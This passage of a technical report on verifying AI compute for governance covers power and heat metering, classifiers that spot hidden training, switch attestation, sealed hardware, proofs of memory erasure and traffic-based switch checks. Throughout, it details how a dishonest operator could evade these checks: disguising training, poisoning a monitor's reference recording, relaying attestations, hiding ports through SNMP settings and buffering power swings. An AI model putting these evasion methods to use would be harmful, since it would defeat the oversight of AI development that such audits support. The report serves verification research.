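Slowing the servers down to save power sacrifices relatively little computation. In an idealised chip whose clock speed rises in proportion to voltage, with all power going into switching, power grows with the cube of the clock speed. Cutting power by a quarter then slows the chip by only about 9%. At that speed, the full cluster would perform about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days while using the same electricity as the declared cluster. This is below the American threshold of 10²⁶, but another week of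 training would bring the total above it. Real servers would lose more speed, because memory, fans and network cards also need power.

A site may also contain storage, offices and servers that answer users' queries. If the operator declares the 8,192 extra accelerators as servers for users, the electricity bill matches the declaration. The verifier then needs separate meters for each hall or row, and must check that no cable bypasses the meters.

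The same problem arises when an intruder connects accelerators that the operator already owns. Total power draw rises if those accelerators were idle before joining the training run, but it may hardly change if they were already busy with other work.

Measuring heat can reveal electricity use that the meter misses, because nearly all the power a server uses becomes heat, whichever feed it came from. If cooling water warms by 10°C as it passes through the building, removing 320 kW takes about 7.6 litres a second, and removing 10.2 MW takes about 245. A verifier could install its own flow meter and thermometers on the pipes. The operator's building control system would be a poor substitute, because the operator controls its readings as much as it controls a switch's. The verifier also needs to measure every route by which heat leaves, including any separate cooling loop and any air that fans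 blow outside.

### From energy to operations

Even a perfect power reading gives only a loose limit on how much computation took place. A chip uses less energy per operation when it works with shorter numbers, when more of the numbers are zeros, or when it runs at a lower voltage. The operator controls all of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this leaves room for on a single GPU when the verifier trusts the total energy reading and has confirmed the declared work:

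hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of their possible energy cost + range of possible idle energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

In measurements on NVIDIA A100s, a declared operation in a 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the least energy-intensive hidden operation, in an 8-bit format, used 0.51 picojoules. The idle power was uncertain by 41.2 watts.

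The worst case occurs when the declared work runs at 131 trillion operations a second, about 42% of the GPU's capacity of 312 trillion. The uncertainty in the power used by that work is 143 watts. Adding the uncertainty in idle power gives 184 watts, enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the GPU's declared capacity. Hidden work can exceed that capacity because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast. It must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which is just long enough at this utilisation.

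This bound assumes that every uncertainty takes its worst value at once, which may not be possible. Kimpson and colleagues also built a disguised run that hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. The true limit for this setup therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The verifier can reduce the bound from about 1 to 0.34 by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware, but only if it knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran. Several further assumptions, including one about the kind of work the operator is hiding, reduce it to 0.059. The energy figures came from the GPU's own counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory but would be a self-report in an audit. Extending the bound from one GPU to a whole facility remains an open problem because the operator can choose how to spread the declared work across machines.

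### Telling training from other work

If an operator declares that its extra accelerators serve users, the verifier needs to know whether they are training a model instead. Training updates the model's parameters, but inference (answering queries) does not. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled recordings to tell the two apart.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still said that such classifiers had not been shown to withstand deliberate evasion. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published a systematic test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, reading nine built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and raised false alarms on about 3% of windows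 without training.

Over five rounds, they also invented disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and could, for example, pause training whenever the copy began to detect it. Such tactics evaded the previous round's classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of them, the classifier caught 43–87% of those it had not been trained on. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. That case is more relevant to a large cluster, although the tests used at most eight GPUs.

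All these readings came from the GPU being checked, through software that a dishonest operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold against such an operator only if the GPU protects the counters from tampering, signs the readings with a key held in hardware, and proves that the monitoring software is genuine. Without these protections, altered software could replay readings from permitted work, and no classifier, however accurate, would detect the substitution.

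*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) considers the case where both the server and the GPU may be untrustworthy, and estimates activity from the timing of measurement computations. The method avoids the built-in counters but still runs on the operator's hardware.

A sensor outside the GPU comes closer to independence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, which causes a brief dip in power because it depends mostly on moving data through memory.

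A classifier trained on the other disguises caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The exception mixed inference with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The classifier caught this disguise in 48–88% of traces, and an extra rule that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%, depending on the disguise and the model.

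Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying workloads from power readings would be difficult against a state, but more feasible if the verifier first had temporary access to the operator's code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related idea on one H200. The monitor is trained only on declared work and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

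The monitor's weakness is its reference recording, which the verifier has to make while the operator's machine does the declared work. The alarm threshold depended on 340 five-second windows. Adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the recording hid one of the disguised runs completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms and still recognised ordinary training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. The probe also missed the current that reached the GPU through its circuit-board slot, so its coverage was incomplete even though it was independent.

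Metering the power supply of a whole facility is simpler than fitting a probe to each of 32,768 accelerators. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies what such a meter could detect. When many accelerators train together, they alternate between computing at high power and communicating at lower power, about once a second. The frequency of this cycle drifts as parts of the cluster slow down or recover. The paper's detector divides the power reading into 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searches for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

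On simulated data, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs and falsely flagged 1% of inference workloads. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so utility meters that record a total every 15 or 30 minutes would not work.

Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was effective. It hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale experiments, a model trained this way needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same quality.

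These figures come from a mathematical model of a data centre and exclude equipment that could flatten the power draw completely, which may be a serious omission. In the model, power drops by about 30% of its peak for less than half a second at a time. For a 30 MW cluster, each drop is only about 1 kWh. Storage would need to deliver megawatts to smooth it out, but only briefly. Data-centre operators already have a legitimate reason to install such storage, because these swings cause problems for the grid.

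### Power and wiring

In the example, the declared accelerators are openly training, so detecting training at the site is consistent with the declaration. The detector would provide new information only if the operator had declared that the other 8,192 accelerators were serving users and the verifier could measure them separately.

Verifier-owned meters on every feed, with heat measurements to catch on-site generation, can set an upper limit on the number of working servers at the site. If the meters show 30.7 MW of server power and no useful server could run on less than 7.5 kW, at most about 4,096 servers were working, with 32,768 accelerators in total. That is the size of the actual cluster, so the reading would not rule out any of the hidden machines. If the minimum were 9 kW, the limit would fall to about 27,300 accelerators. The limit depends more on how well the verifier knows the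 servers' minimum power draw than on the quality of the meter.

The meters can't show which of those servers worked together. A block with 1,024 accelerators on one training run uses about as much electricity and gives off about as much heat as a block with 768 on one training run and 256 on another.

Separate power readings for each row of racks might hint at whether two groups of accelerators are in the same run. Every step of a synchronised run waits for the slowest accelerator, so groups in the same run should slow down and recover together. None of these studies tested that idea. Two separate runs with the same schedule could also produce matching power patterns, and groups that exchange gradients only occasionally might show no common pattern. To establish that two groups exchanged data, the verifier would need evidence from the switches, the traffic or the cables between them.

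## Hardware attestation of network devices: what it proves and what it leaves open

Power meters can't show which servers exchanged data, so an auditor has to get that information from the switches. Hardware attestation lets the auditor ask a switch for a signed record of the software it started. The signature is made with a key that the switch's main processor cannot read, so altered software should be unable to forge it.

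### From power-on to signature

Many switches have secure boot, in which each piece of start-up software checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece and runs it only if the signature is valid. Secure boot sends no evidence outside the device. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) points out that it also needs no secrets, because the device holds only a public key that nobody should be able to overwrite. An attesting device, by contrast, must hold a private key, and anyone who extracts that key can forge the device's attestations.

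Attestation relies on a related process called measured boot, in which each piece of software records a hash of the next. The record goes into a protected chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is separate from the main processor. The usual sequence is:

1. A small piece of code runs first. It hashes the next piece, the boot loader, and sends the hash (the "measurement") to the protected chip.
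2. The chip folds the measurement into a register by the rule new = H(old || measurement), where H is the hash function and || joins two numbers end to end. Software can't write to this register in any other way, and the register returns to its starting value only when the device restarts.
3. The boot loader hashes the operating system and sends that measurement to the chip before starting it. Later stages do the same for whatever they load, and the switch keeps a log of the individual measurements.
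4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, so that the operator can't replay an old signature.
5. The chip signs the nonce and the register with its attestation key.
6. The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the register from the log, and compares each measurement with a reference value, which usually comes from the manufacturer.

The folding rule prevents later software from erasing an earlier entry. Suppose the register starts at 0. B is the hash of the boot loader, S is the hash of the approved operating system, and A is the hash of an altered one.

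| Stage | Register with approved system | Register with altered system |
|---|---|---|
| Power-on | 0 | 0 |
| Boot loader measured | r = H(0 \|\| B) | r = H(0 \|\| B) |
| Operating system measured | good = H(r \|\| S) | bad = H(r \|\| A) |

The boot loader records A before the altered system runs, so the register already contains "bad" when that system starts. The altered system can send further measurements, but the chip folds each of them into "bad". If it sends S, the result is H(bad || S), which differs from "good". To repair the register, it would need a number m for which H(bad || m) = good. For a sound 256-bit hash, the best known method is to try about 2²⁵⁶ values, which would take around 10⁵⁹ seconds at 10¹⁸ tries a second. The altered system could delete A from the log, but then the log would no longer reproduce the register's value.

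All of this depends on the code that runs first, which is part of the root of trust and which nothing measures. If somebody alters that code, it can send B to the chip no matter what it loads. Ruiloba Portilla notes that a root in hardware is hard to patch, while one in firmware is easier to update but also easier to compromise, so designers try to keep it small. Measured boot would record the 2014 Cisco malware, which was in the start-up code, if an unaltered earlier stage hashed that code, but would miss it if the start-up code was itself the first stage.

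The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, named these roles in RFC 9334 (2023). The attester is the device that produces the evidence, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party acts on the result. RFC 9683 (2024) applies the scheme to routers and switches with TPMs. An auditor can be the verifier or use a verification service that the manufacturer runs. If it uses the manufacturer's service, it depends on the manufacturer for the key's certificate, the reference values and the verdict.

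Support for attestation is uneven across the devices in AI clusters. NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network cards and its data-centre accelerators from the H100 onwards can sign reports about their firmware. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also treats remote attestation as an existing feature of advanced chips. Some Cisco switches and routers can sign their boot measurements together with a number that the caller supplies. An auditor can use a switch's TPM for attestation only if the operating system lets an outsider request the signed register and the manufacturer publishes reference values for that model and software version. The auditor would have to check both conditions for every type of switch in the cluster.

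### Four claims behind one signature

Calling a switch trustworthy combines four claims, and a valid attestation signature supports some of them much more strongly than others.

| Claim | What a valid signature contributes | What could still make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The device is genuine | The key belongs to a chip that the manufacturer certified | A stolen key, or altered hardware around a genuine chip |
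| It started known software | The recorded hashes match the reference values | An altered first stage, or firmware that nothing measures |
| It still runs that software | Little, because the record describes what the switch loaded | A change in memory after loading |
| Its reports about its links are true | Nothing directly | The operator's settings, a flaw in the software, or equipment that the switch can't detect |

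Attestation identifies only the software that the switch measures. The management controller or the programmable logic may start separately from the operating system, in which case a signed hash of the operating system gives no information about their firmware.

A measurement taken at start-up can't show that a switch is still running the software it started with. Cisco's two malware samples from 2013 changed only the running memory, so the measurement would still have matched the expected value. Ruiloba Portilla says that the chain of measurements can continue into the operating system and its applications, which would record a malicious program when the switch loads it. But code that an attacker injects into a program already in memory may not be recorded. A verifier can reduce this risk by requiring a restart just before it sends the nonce, which would remove any malicious code that existed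 only in memory. A dishonest operator could still let the switch start cleanly, pass the test, and then alter the memory.

Approved software can also contain flaws. The reference value identifies a file, which may be an old version with a known vulnerability. *Part II* of a three-part study of hardware guarantees for AI (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes rollback protection, which makes a device refuse firmware older than a version number in its secure memory. A verifier can also reject the hashes of outdated versions. Neither measure helps with flaws that nobody has reported, or with code that an attacker inserted at the manufacturer before the hash was computed.

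Suppose, though, that all 512 spine switches in the example cluster are genuine and run flawless approved software for the whole ninety days. That software would detect 64 live leaf-facing ports on each spine. The operator could no longer hide 16 of them by altering the firmware, but could still hide them through the switch's settings. SNMP, the monitoring protocol, has a standard feature for restricting what each user can read, down to individual ports, so the operator could give the auditor an account that shows only 48. Every hash would still match, because the software is unmodified. The auditor therefore needs either full administrator access to read the settings or a measurement that includes the configuration file.

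The operator could also hide servers without tampering with any attested device. It could put an unlisted switch in the middle of a cable between a declared leaf and a declared spine, and attach the hidden servers there. If the unlisted switch passes neighbour messages through unchanged, the leaf and the spine will report each other as neighbours, and neither can detect the switch between them. Attestation would still hinder this operator, because the hidden servers would have to share the cable's bandwidth with the declared ones, which would slow the training.

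### Genuine signatures from the wrong switch

An altered switch that receives a nonce can forward it to an unaltered switch of the same model and return that switch's signed measurements as its own. The signature is valid and fresh, and the measurements match the reference values, but they describe the unaltered switch.

An intruder could relay measurements signed by a neighbouring switch. RFC 9683 addresses this by having the verifier check that two certificates belong to the same device, one for the key that secures the switch's connection to the verifier and one for the key that signs the measurements. If the verifier also has the expected serial number, the intruder can't use the neighbouring switch's signature.

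A dishonest operator can cheat more easily, because it writes the list of serial numbers. It can declare a clean switch with 48 active ports that it keeps in a back room, and leave the spine switch that carries the traffic off every list. Reading the serial number on the casing proves little, since labels are easy to replace. A better test would be to unplug a cable from the spine switch in the rack and see whether the attested switch immediately loses the signal on that port. The operator could automate a matching response in the back room, but it would have to anticipate the test and keep the two switches synchronized.

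Having many switches helps the verifier somewhat, because each switch has its own key. If the verifier sends nonces to all 512 spines at the same time, the operator needs 512 clean decoys or 512 stolen keys. Without attestation, it could have copied one altered file to every spine. But 512 extra switches would be a small expense for a company that has already concealed 8,192 accelerators, 1,024 servers and 256 leaf switches.

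Those hidden leaves and servers never receive a nonce, because the verifier challenges only the devices on the operator's list. Like tamper-proof meters on declared chips, attestation can authenticate the devices in an inventory but can't detect devices left off it. In the example, only the spines can reveal the hidden devices, so the spines are the most valuable devices to attest and the most tempting to fake.

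### When the root of trust fails

In May 2019 the security firm Red Balloon disclosed a flaw called Thrangrycat in Cisco's Trust Anchor module, which checks the start-up code in many of the company's routers, switches and firewalls before the main processor may continue. The module kept its logic in a reprogrammable chip, and an attacker with administrator rights could permanently change that logic so that the device started altered software with the check disabled. Red Balloon demonstrated this on a Cisco ASR 1001-X router. The design assumed that the module's logic could not be changed, but software on the same device could rewrite it, so the device's owner could exploit the flaw as well as an intruder.

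Three attacks from autumn 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas inside a server's main processor that can attest to the code they contain. All three required physical access to place a device on the connection between the processor and its memory. WireTap recovered an attestation key from an Intel server with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, recovered attestation keys from fully updated servers with DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With a stolen key, the researchers could make an AI workload appear to be protected by NVIDIA's confidential computing when it was not. Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim to protect against physical attacks of this kind.

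These attacks don't expose the attestation key of a switch with a TPM, because the key stays inside the TPM and never crosses the memory connection. They matter more for the servers and accelerators in a cluster, and for any scheme in which a server's TEE attests to the network's state. A remote intruder can't attach hardware to a memory module, but an operator can. Each key the operator extracts gives it a lasting advantage, because a signature forged with a real key is indistinguishable from a genuine one, and the manufacturer can revoke the key only if it learns of the theft.

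Petrie and Aarne judged in April 2025 that TEE-backed records of AI workloads would probably not withstand a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access, although they might suffice for domestic regulation. Ruiloba Portilla takes a similar view of commercial security features in general, because manufacturers don't usually design them to resist such an attacker.

### The case for sealing the hardware

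One way to stop an operator from tampering with hardware is to block physical access to it. Petrie and Aarne call their version of this approach flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" beside each accelerator observes what the accelerator does and signs statements about it, and a secure enclosure around both protects them from tampering.

Nobody can realistically audit an entire accelerator, because its design is secret and must be fast. A guarantee processor can be small and slow enough for its designers to publish the full design. Third parties could then scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and accepting the answer that at least two agree on.

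For checking past conduct, the enclosure need not be unbreakable. It only has to show afterwards that somebody opened it, and the operator has to avoid leaving traces on nearly every device. Suppose the operator has opened the enclosures of all 512 spines, and an inspector who examines one has just a 10% chance of noticing. If those chances are independent, examining 40 of them exposes the operator with probability

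1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 98.5%

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that detecting tampering on one device is independent of detecting it on another. If the operator can open the enclosure without leaving a trace that inspectors know how to look for, the chance of detection is zero for each device and for all 40 together.

Petrie and Aarne also describe stronger enclosures. One derives the secret key from physical properties of the enclosure wall, such as the electrical characteristics of a mesh inside it, so that cutting the wall destroys the key. Another detects an intrusion and permanently disables the accelerator. Disabling it would be necessary for promises about future use, since an operator willing to be caught could otherwise break the seal and keep using the accelerator.

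Sealed enclosures are hard to engineer. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid passing through the enclosure has to remove. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but an attacker who opens one gains access to everything in it, and something inside will need repair sooner. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If each repair means opening a seal, inspectors will find many seals broken for innocent reasons, and an operator could hide tampering among them.

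Switches might be easier to enclose than accelerators because a cluster has fewer switches. The example cluster has 1,280 declared leaf and spine switches and 24,576 declared accelerators. A small audited monitor inside a sealed spine switch could count the switch's live ports without relying on the operator's software. Petrie and Aarne mention that switches could host such a monitor but don't develop the idea. They focus on accelerators and network cards, which could also use encryption keys to control what joins a cluster.

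Petrie and Aarne think that a nation-state could likely defeat the best tamper-resistant enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. If that cost is high, a state might still be unable to afford it for thousands of devices, which is probably the most defensible form of their position. When they wrote, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest tamper-resistance rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. None of the four has a publicly known break, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that, from when a manufacturer starts work, accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier development, so they also look at parts that could be added to existing machines.

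### Whose chip would rivals trust?

A verifier who suspects the makers of a sealed processor cannot rely on it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya recommends that researchers strongly de-prioritise work on processors that two rival states could both trust. It is hard to prove that a chip has no malicious function. Researchers have shown that such a function can be added just by changing the impurities that give the chip's silicon its electrical properties. The altered chip has no extra circuits and the same layout as a good one, and is nearly impossible to distinguish from it even under an electron microscope.

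According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides of a treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. AI verification would need a more capable chip in less time. Some AI chips are already distrusted. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts that China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. The allegation is not proof of a backdoor, but a government that makes it is unlikely to accept an attestation signed by the same company's hardware.

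*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of chip manufacturing by Ilhan and others to argue that no single verification technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Possible attacks include malicious circuit designs bought from outside suppliers, altered impurities, and swapping one piece of silicon for another inside the finished package. Nobody can patch any of these after installation. In the paper's own design, a device taps the data centre's cables, and each side relies on processors that only it trusts, then compares its results with the other side's.

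In their survey *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find that no single countermeasure is sufficient and recommend that manufacturers combine several, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips. They want neutral third parties to do the verifying, and expect this to help even geopolitical competitors cooperate. A supporter of FlexHEG could therefore cite the same finding as a reason to layer defences around a small, simple processor.

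Both camps would run the same calculation on hardware from different sources, but they handle disagreement between the results differently. Petrie and Aarne use a two-out-of-three vote, so a state that secretly controls two of the manufacturers controls the result. Cankaya's system releases a result only if all the processors agree, so neither side can push through a false answer alone. However, either side can block a true one, so the parties would need rules for investigating repeated failures.

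Cankaya's alternative requires continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and what they touch, inspection of the optical parts, and a guarded perimeter. A state that allows all this has already given up much of the secrecy it would need to hide a row of racks. Where such access is not politically feasible, a sealed chip may be the only option, despite its uncertainties.

The dispute over trusting the manufacturer matters much less for an audit under a state law. The auditor and the company are in the same country and may already buy equipment from the same few manufacturers, and neither has a particular reason to think the manufacturer is working for the other. The operator's physical access is a more pressing concern, which enclosures and inspections address directly.

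### Timed questions and proofs of erasure

Some checks need no protected chip in the audited device. They rely on a physical limit instead of a secret key, such as how long it takes to fetch data or how much a memory can hold. In a timed challenge, the verifier requests the contents of randomly chosen memory locations and allows so little time that only a device storing the data locally can answer. Ruiloba Portilla classifies such methods as cheaper but weaker than hardware attestation.

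Reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, by Cankaya's figures. Fetching the data from another server over a fast network adds one to two microseconds. The network card's own timing may vary by tens or low hundreds of nanoseconds, so on a carefully tuned path the added delay should be about ten times as large as that variation. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's in this way.

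Earlier systems mostly avoided the network by placing the timer very close to the device. SAGE times a checksum that occupies a whole GPU, but its timer runs in a TEE on the same server, so the method still depends on a protected processor. MULTIPASS uses an external microcontroller on a dedicated link.

A proof of secure erasure uses capacity as well as time. The verifier has the device fill its entire memory with numbers that can't be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen ones. If the device can return them all, it has no room left for anything else, including malware. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a 2026 post about experiments at the engineering company Amodo Design, describes a version that avoids sending all those numbers over the network. The verifier sends a short seed, and the device calculates a label for each memory location n:

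L(n) = H(n || L(p₁) || … || L(pₖ))

The device must calculate the labels at locations p₁ to pₖ, the "parents" of n, before it can calculate the label at n. A cheater who discards a label must therefore repeat a long series of hashes if the verifier requests it. The test is sound if q < γ, where q is the number of hashes a cheater can compute before the deadline and γ is the smallest number needed to recover a missing label.

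Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond. Its server's processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so q, the number it could compute within the deadline, was 40,900. The designers set γ to 65,536, about 60% higher than q. An operator might overcome that margin by secretly fitting a faster processor. A shorter deadline would widen the margin.

Labels that are hard to recompute also take a lot of computation to make. Filling 130 GiB of memory takes about 4.4 billion labels, but the device has to calculate 9.1 trillion to produce them, which would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into smaller pieces cuts the time sharply. From measurements on a server with H200 accelerators, samdorey estimates that filling the working memory of one GB200 compute tray, a much larger machine, would take 43 minutes. Including the tray's disks could raise that to more than 24 hours, because the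 disks write slowly once their fast cache is full. These figures are corrected from the original post, which left out part of the security requirement.

A device can't recompute a label within the one-millisecond deadline, but it could fetch one from a helper machine in the next rack that stores the labels, since data-centre switches forward traffic in microseconds. To prevent this, the verifier would have to shorten the deadline to about a microsecond, disconnect the device from everything else, or wipe all the machines at once.

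Amodo has not tested network switches, and samdorey lists wiping their memory as an open question. The program that does the erasing must itself stay in memory, along with a minimal operating system, and Amodo aims to keep this unerased portion below 1 GiB. That is far too little to hide a large model, which would need hundreds of gigabytes, but it is ample room for altered switch firmware. In Amodo's trial on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the program erased just over 1,900 MB of 2 GB. The remaining 100 MB or so would hold all 67 MB of router code in Cisco's example.

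If someone could shrink the remainder enough, the questioning would be quick. On a switch with 32 GB of memory, altered code that occupies 67 MB takes up about 0.2%. Each random question then has a 0.2% chance of hitting a missing label, and some 1,400 questions would expose the code with 95% probability. The verifier could then load clean software and start the switch in a known state without using an attestation key. It would still have to make sure that nobody altered the switch afterwards.

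The test also takes the switch out of service. Ruling out a helper probably means unplugging the switch's cables, which in the example would reveal the 16 extra cables on a spine even without the test.

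## Testing a switch by the traffic it carries

An altered switch can omit ports from its reports, but it still has to move packets or the cluster stops working. An auditor can therefore ignore the reports and check whether packets arrive, how long they take and which devices they pass through. The switch stays in service during such a test, unlike during a memory wipe. Researchers designed most of these tests for network operators who feared that an intruder had altered their switches, and the tests suit that problem better than an audit of the operator.

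### Test packets that look like ordinary ones

The usual diagnostic tools, ping and traceroute, send special packets and wait for replies. An altered switch can recognise these packets and handle them correctly while dropping or copying others. Test packets must therefore look like ordinary traffic, and the surest way to achieve this is to use the traffic the switch already carries.

Barak, Goldberg and Xiao (2009), in *Protocols and Lower Bounds for Failure Localization in the Internet*, describe how to do so. A sender and a receiver share a secret key k that the switches between them don't have. For each packet d, both compute f(k, d), a number between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. They treat the packet as a test if

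f(k, d) ÷ 2ⁿ < p

where p is the proportion of packets they want to test. The receiver acknowledges each test packet with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the right secret key can compute. If V acknowledgements are missing after T packets, the sender estimates the failure rate as V ÷ (pT).

A switch without the key can't single out the test packets for good treatment. If it drops 1% of all packets at random, the chance that 500 test packets all get through is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

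The acknowledgements need protection too. If every switch on the route sent its own acknowledgement, the timing would show which switch sent it, and an altered switch could discard an unaltered switch's acknowledgements to make it look faulty. Barak and colleagues prevent this by having the receiver send all the acknowledgements, in nested layers that look the same whichever switch they are for.

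This test would not detect the altered spines in the example cluster, because they deliver every packet between declared servers intact and on time. Flooding the network with test traffic would probably not help either, because a spine switch can usually run all its ports at full speed at once. Traffic on the 16 hidden ports then takes no capacity from the other 48.

### Comparing both ends of a cable

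Neighbouring devices can also compare what one sent with what the other received. Suppose a leaf sends 1,000 packets through a spine to another leaf, which receives 980. To hide the loss, the spine must report either that only 980 arrived, which contradicts the first leaf, or that it forwarded all 1,000, which contradicts the second.

A switch could drop 20 packets and send 20 of its own without changing a simple packet count. Barak and colleagues therefore use a "sketch", a small array of counters that each device updates with a keyed hash of every packet. Subtracting one device's sketch from another's gives an estimate of how many packets differ, whether a switch lost, changed or added them. The sketch's memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of packets, and the method adds two messages per measurement period.

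A contradiction between two neighbours doesn't show which of them is at fault. *Network Layer Protocols With Byzantine Robustness* (Perlman, 1988) studied networks in which some nodes keep running but behave arbitrarily, for example by forging or delaying messages. Perlman found that asking the nodes about a packet's progress could identify two nodes, at least one of which was faulty.

Barak and colleagues explain why nobody can trace a fault on a single path more precisely than to a link. The sender gets the same evidence whether the second node ignores everything the first one sends or the first node discards the messages and falsely reports that the second isn't responding. A cluster's many crossing paths help narrow the fault down. If one spine disagrees with all 24 of its declared leaves, then either the spine is faulty or all 24 leaves are, so a technician would check the spine first.

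Barak and colleagues also prove that secure fault location is impossible unless every node on the path has some secret information, such as a key. They doubt that competing internet companies would cooperate to set up these keys. A single company can set them up much more easily within its own cluster, but it could then use them to forge the evidence.

Comparing counts fails when the switches at both ends of a cable have been altered, because they can report matching numbers. A discrepancy then appears only if the packets reach a device that reports accurately. In the example, each hidden cable connects the altered spine to an undeclared leaf, which the operator also controls.

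Comparing the traffic at both ends of a cable also fails to detect an unlisted switch in the middle, because what each end sends would match what the other receives. Perlman noted that a faulty node can imitate a plain link in this way. She proposed encrypting the traffic on each hop, which prevents the hidden node from choosing whose packets to block but doesn't reveal its presence.

### WedgeTail: comparing actual paths with expected ones

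*WedgeTail* (Shaghaghi, Kaafar and Jha, 2017) compares whole paths instead of single cables. It is designed for software-defined networks, in which a central program called the controller works out the forwarding rules and the switches apply them. The paper assumes that an adversary may control some or all of the switches and can make them drop, copy, misroute, delay, change or invent packets. SPHINX, an earlier system, needed most switches to be honest. The paper also assumes that the controller is trustworthy and that a switch may misreport anything except its own identity.

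It works in four steps:

1. WedgeTail intercepts the rules that the controller sends to the switches and uses them to maintain a virtual copy of the network.
2. It calculates from this copy which paths each packet may take.
3. It finds the path that the packet actually took, either from a separate tool that records packet histories or by hashing parts of the packet's header into a label and following that label from switch to switch.
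4. It compares the two paths, starting with the switches that handle the most traffic.

The kind of mismatch indicates what went wrong:

| Actual path | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| All the expected switches and an extra one | A switch copied the packet to a third party |
| An unexpected switch in place of an expected one | A switch misrouted the packet |
| Only some of the expected switches | A switch dropped the packet |
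| None of the expected switches, because the label is unknown | A switch changed or invented the packet |
| The expected switches, but too slowly | A switch delayed the packet |

The mismatch also suggests which switch is at fault. If a packet should go through switches A, B, C, D and E but goes through A, B, F and E, the suspect is B, where the paths separate.

Shaghaghi and colleagues planted 500 attacks in three simulated networks, and WedgeTail detected all of them. Of these attacks, 108 involved four to nine malicious switches.

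| Simulated network | Switches | Forwarding rules | Planted attacks | Average detection time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AARNet | 12 | 391 | 50 | 54 seconds |
| Zib54 | 54 | 21,387 | 250 | 12 minutes |
| Sprint | 316 | 15.6 million | 200 | 93 minutes |

In tests where congestion caused some non-malicious packet loss, WedgeTail's accuracy was between 98.8% and 99.4%. It didn't delay users' traffic because it analyses snapshots of the network. It used at most about 15% of the processor and 18% of the memory of a desktop-class machine. Even 93 minutes would be quick enough for a 90-day training run.

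The perfect score is limited evidence that WedgeTail works, because the planted attacks were of the same five kinds that its rules define. More seriously, the version that Shaghaghi and colleagues built learns the actual paths from messages that the switches send to the controller, which is hard to reconcile with a threat model in which every switch may be malicious. If all the switches were altered, they could report the expected path for every packet, whatever they had done with it. The experiments concentrated on switches that mishandled packets, not on switches that also coordinated false reports.

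The example cluster shows this weakness. The hidden leaves send no messages to WedgeTail, and the altered spines could omit from their own messages any packet sent to those leaves. WedgeTail would have records only of packets between declared servers, all on their expected paths.

### SDNsec: packets that carry a record of their path

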